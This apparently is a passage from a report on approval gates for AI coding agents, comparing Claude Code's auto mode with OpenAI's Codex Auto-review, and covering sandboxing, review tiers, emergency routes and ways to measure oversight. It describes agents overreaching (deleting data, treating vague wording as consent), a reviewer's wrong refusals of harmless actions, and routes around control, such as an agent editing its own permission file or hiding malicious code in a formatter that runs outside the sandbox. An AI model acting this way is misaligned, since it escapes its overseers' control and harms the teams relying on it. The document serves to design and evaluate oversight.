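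The most the shop can lose before anyone notices is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days between checks. If a manager takes a quick look through the refunds every morning, that is $3,000. If she looks once a week, it is $21,000. To keep the loss at $3,000 with weekly checks, the shop would have to lower the cap to about $430 a day, which the agent would reach after eleven ordinary refunds.

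Software teams can now write advance approvals for code. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Approvals, which reads a policy file that the team keeps with its code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require human sign-off for others. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the feature in observe-only mode. A team could use that period to compare Claude's decisions with its reviewers' and examine every disagreement. The team should also require a person's approval for any change to the policy file, or an agent could widen its own permissions with an edit that looks routine.

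The class of allowed actions has to be narrow, and it is easy to misjudge how narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends allowing a precise command such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, and warns against allowing everything that starts with "python". But the agent may have written those tests itself, and if the rule lets them run with full access to the machine, it also allows whatever the agent put in them.

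### Isolating the agent

In a sandbox, the agent can work without asking because its mistakes can't spread. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes default settings that let Codex change files in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones such as its own settings. Codex can also read most files on the computer, because programming tools depend on files outside the project folder, but it has no network access.

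Letting an agent act without approval inside a sandbox can remove most requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. They call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratio depends on the work and the settings. The share would be far lower for an agent that mostly emails customers, because those emails have to leave the sandbox.

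Isolation takes time to set up and maintain. With the network off, for example, Codex can't download a software package that the project needs. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. If too many mundane actions still need review, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary before teaching a reviewer to keep approving them.

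An agent in a sandbox can also cause harm outside it later, through a file it has changed. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies the layout of code. An agent could insert malicious code into the project's copy of Prettier, in a folder that the usual list of changes often leaves out. If the engineer's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox. Something similar could happen in an office if an isolated agent prepared a spreadsheet of payments that the bank software loaded every night. The organisation still needs a check before other systems rely on the agent's work.

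### Review close to the work

For changes that need a second opinion, DORA recommends peer review during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. A colleague who works on the same code can judge a change without waiting for a weekly meeting or first learning what the system does. The tests run in minutes and let her focus on things they can't check, such as whether anyone still needs the database. DORA would keep the change board for coordination between teams and for business decisions that need senior agreement.

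DORA also recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use for emergency changes. If an urgent fix can go through ordinary review in fifteen minutes, nobody gains much by calling a routine change urgent.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has taken this further than most. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which Claude writes about 90% of the code, tests it and reviews it before any person looks. Open findings from the automated reviews block the change. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always need human approval. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the same post, gives examples. Documentation and features that only employees can see need no human approval if the automated checks pass, ordinary product changes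 need one approver, and the riskiest code needs two.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but users are affected by the number of faults, not the share. If merged changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes. The team also changed several things at once, including releasing new features to employees first, so the figures don't show how much the risk tiers contributed.

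The team wants most changes to go through with at most one person involved, who may be the author. This doesn't meet the usual requirement for segregation of duties, but it may be reasonable for code that the team can switch off in seconds. A bank that did the same for payments would lose the protection a second person provides.

The automated reviewers may also share the author's blind spots. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) points out that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude. Paddo's logs can't separate out the blind spots of a different company's model or a different version, but a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and a fresh review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the rate is high enough that a team relying on one model should try a second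 one on a sample of its changes.

### How auto mode decides

Automated reviewers can also decide on single actions while the agent works. Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, works in this order:

1. Fixed rules apply first. They let through tools that only read or search, along with narrow permissions that the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can see and undo them in the version history.
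3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a model that gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model examines the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The model checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

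With the second look, the reviewer blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more overreaching ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. For a developer whose agent makes 144 calls a day, that cuts wrong refusals from about twelve a day to fewer than one. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, the figure Anthropic reports for the whole system. For its most dangerous actions, an organisation could instead send whatever the quick check flags straight to a person.

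In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the model identified the danger but treated vague wording as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. People would probably make this mistake too, and the remedy for both is to name the dangerous step and ask about it.

Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who explicitly wants to do this can still do so, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. For a firmer prohibition, an administrator can write a deny rule, which according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* blocks the action in every mode, including the one that skips ordinary prompts.

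When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a refusal doesn't usually make anyone wait. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the job.

These limits are a sensible backstop. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would wrongly block twenty actions in about 5,000 harmless ones. A session that reaches the limit much sooner probably has a specific problem, such as an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result. Poor configuration can also be the cause. Anthropic's default settings trust only the working folder and the project's own online copies, so the reviewer blocks writing to the team's cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings.

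### What happened when people used it

Auto mode spread quickly. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, called it a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. It has been the default on several plans since August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code now start terminal sessions in it by default. Anthropic extended it to most of its other apps in the autumn.

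Ordinary use is harder to judge than Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The main evidence is the comparison of flagged sessions. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every level of severity tested.

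The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and it also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. The figures support auto mode only if the two flagging rates are fairly similar, and Anthropic doesn't publish them.

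Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. The comparison wasn't randomised, and keen users probably switched first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. Even if it did, somebody may have to review the extra changes. In the earlier example of an approver who can handle six requests an hour, a 25% rise from four requests an hour to five doubles the average turnaround from 30 minutes to an hour. Removing prompts during the work can therefore lengthen the queue for review at the end.

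*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One of the three customers it describes is Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the reviewer is effective, but false alarms alone could produce that rate. If a session contains 25 harmless actions and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, about 10% of sessions will include a wrong refusal.

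The decisions that customers kept for themselves are more informative. A Gusto engineer checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes production changes. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes out. All three had adopted auto mode enthusiastically but still wanted a person to decide on actions that would affect somebody else.

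### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It handles only requests to leave the sandbox, so most actions don't need review. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each request to a person had held up the agent for one minute, it would have waited twelve hours with manual approval and three minutes with Auto-review.

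| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When it stops the agent | Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
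| How a user can overrule it | Leave auto mode or run the command herself | Approve that exact action for one more try, which the reviewer checks again |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's visible messages. It also lets the reviewer look up missing facts, which could help the reviewer tell whether a database is really a test copy. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs on the same actions.

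We can't settle it from their accuracy figures either, because OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in artificial cases, while Anthropic's 83% comes from real ones. OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users approve, but it is little evidence of safety, because some of those users may have been approving by reflex.

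Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not review what happens inside the sandbox. In an earlier post about automated code review, OpenAI said it accepts some misses because people will bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. That is plausible, and it fits with users of both products writing overly broad permissions. But the argument could excuse almost any miss, so a company that uses it should be able to show how many people bypassed the stricter setting.

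### Emergencies

Even a fast approval process needs an exception for when waiting would be worse than a mistake. Many organisations let staff act first and explain afterwards. For example, some hospitals let doctors open records they normally have no right to see if they give a reason that someone can check later.

The danger is that the emergency route becomes the normal one. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a month and 4% are emergencies. Reviewing those 16 afterwards, at half an hour each, takes eight hours. The emergency share was nearly 20% at some of the British financial firms in the FCA's review. If staff start to label ordinary changes as emergencies and the company's share reaches 20%, reviewing the resulting 80 takes 40 hours. Reviewers fall behind, staff learn that nobody reads their explanations, and the emergency route becomes even more attractive.

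A good emergency route lets people act without delay but subjects their use of it to scrutiny. The system could alert the owner of the affected database at once, and someone outside the team could review the action the next working day. The access should cover one action and then expire. OpenAI's override for refused actions works roughly like this, since it applies to a single retry of the exact action and leaves a record. Reviewers should also look for recurring reasons. If half of the emergencies involve restarting the same server, the company should approve that restart in advance.

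Review afterwards can't undo a deletion or a payment, so the emergency route suits only actions that can be reversed, such as locking a hacked administrator's account, which another administrator can unlock ten minutes later. It doesn't suit dropping a production table, and it is hard to think of an emergency that requires doing so.

### An approved alternative to shadow AI

These remedies all apply to people who already have an approved tool. People still waiting for approval to use one have work to do even if personal AI accounts are banned, so many organisations try to offer an approved tool good enough to replace those accounts.

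In February 2026, for example, Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, connected it to the company's main systems and encouraged them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. Vorwerck quotes a manager who says that central records of how people use the tool give the company much more confidence. The article is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show whether shadow AI fell, because it doesn't report how many employees used unapproved AI before February or how many still do. People can use the approved tool for some tasks and a personal account for others.

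A company could measure the effect of an approved tool by counting the employees who connect to outside AI services from its network in the month before the tool arrives and again three months later. If it introduced the tool in one department at a time, it could check the departments still waiting to see whether use was changing anyway. The count would miss people who use their own phones.

An approved tool is likely to help most where staff turned to unapproved ones because they had nothing suitable, a common complaint in Okta's survey. Approving one weak chatbot will not help them. The company also has to keep approving new tools at a reasonable speed, because a tool that was good enough in February may not be by August.

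### How to tell whether the gate works

After making some of these changes, an organisation needs to know whether it shortened the wait or just weakened the review. It can mostly tell from five measures, but each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround at the 50th and 95th percentiles | The typical wait and the long waits that staff remember | It falls when approvers stop reading |
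| Refusal rate | Whether requests or reviewers have changed | It rises when approvers refuse harmless requests |
| Catch rate on planted tests | Whether approvers notice danger | It rises when the tests are obvious or approvers learn to recognise them |
| Share of emergency requests | Whether staff avoid the ordinary route | It falls when staff find a bypass that leaves no record |
| Detected bypass | How many actions had no matching approval | It falls when nobody looks |

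Suppose a company adds an automated reviewer in front of its human approvers. The median turnaround falls from 40 minutes to 10, and the approvers' refusal rate falls from 6% to 2%. If the automated reviewer refuses rule-breaking requests before a person sees them, as AWS recommends, the approvers should have less to refuse, so the lower rate is no cause for concern. But if it only approves harmless requests, a larger share of what reaches the approvers should be dangerous, and their refusal rate should rise. A fall would then suggest that they have started to skim.

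Planted tests can help the company check whether approvers still read requests carefully. If approvers caught 60% of the tests before the change and still do, they are reading about as carefully as they were. If they now catch 30%, the company has lost half of its protection in reaching its ten-minute median. The tests don't cover actions that are never submitted for approval, so an approver could catch every test while staff used a shared password to delete databases.

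The Claude Code team follows similar logic. It tracks the number of human approvals per change and the median and 95th-percentile waits for those approvals. It treats a rise in reversals or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the work elsewhere. This approach suits frequent, visible faults, but it would give little warning of a rare disaster, because a team can go a year without one even with poor reviewers.

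Automated reviewers also need a measure of how often users override their refusals, which Trębacz and colleagues monitor. If users overturn eight refusals in ten, either the reviewer is too strict or the users are too lax, and someone has to read a sample of the cases to find out which.

Sampling is also needed to detect bypassed approvals. A manager could pick 50 high-impact actions a month from the system's own records and look for each one's approval. Even if all 50 were approved, the true share of bypassed actions could be as high as about 6%, so a small company may need several months with no missing approvals before it can conclude that bypassing is rare.
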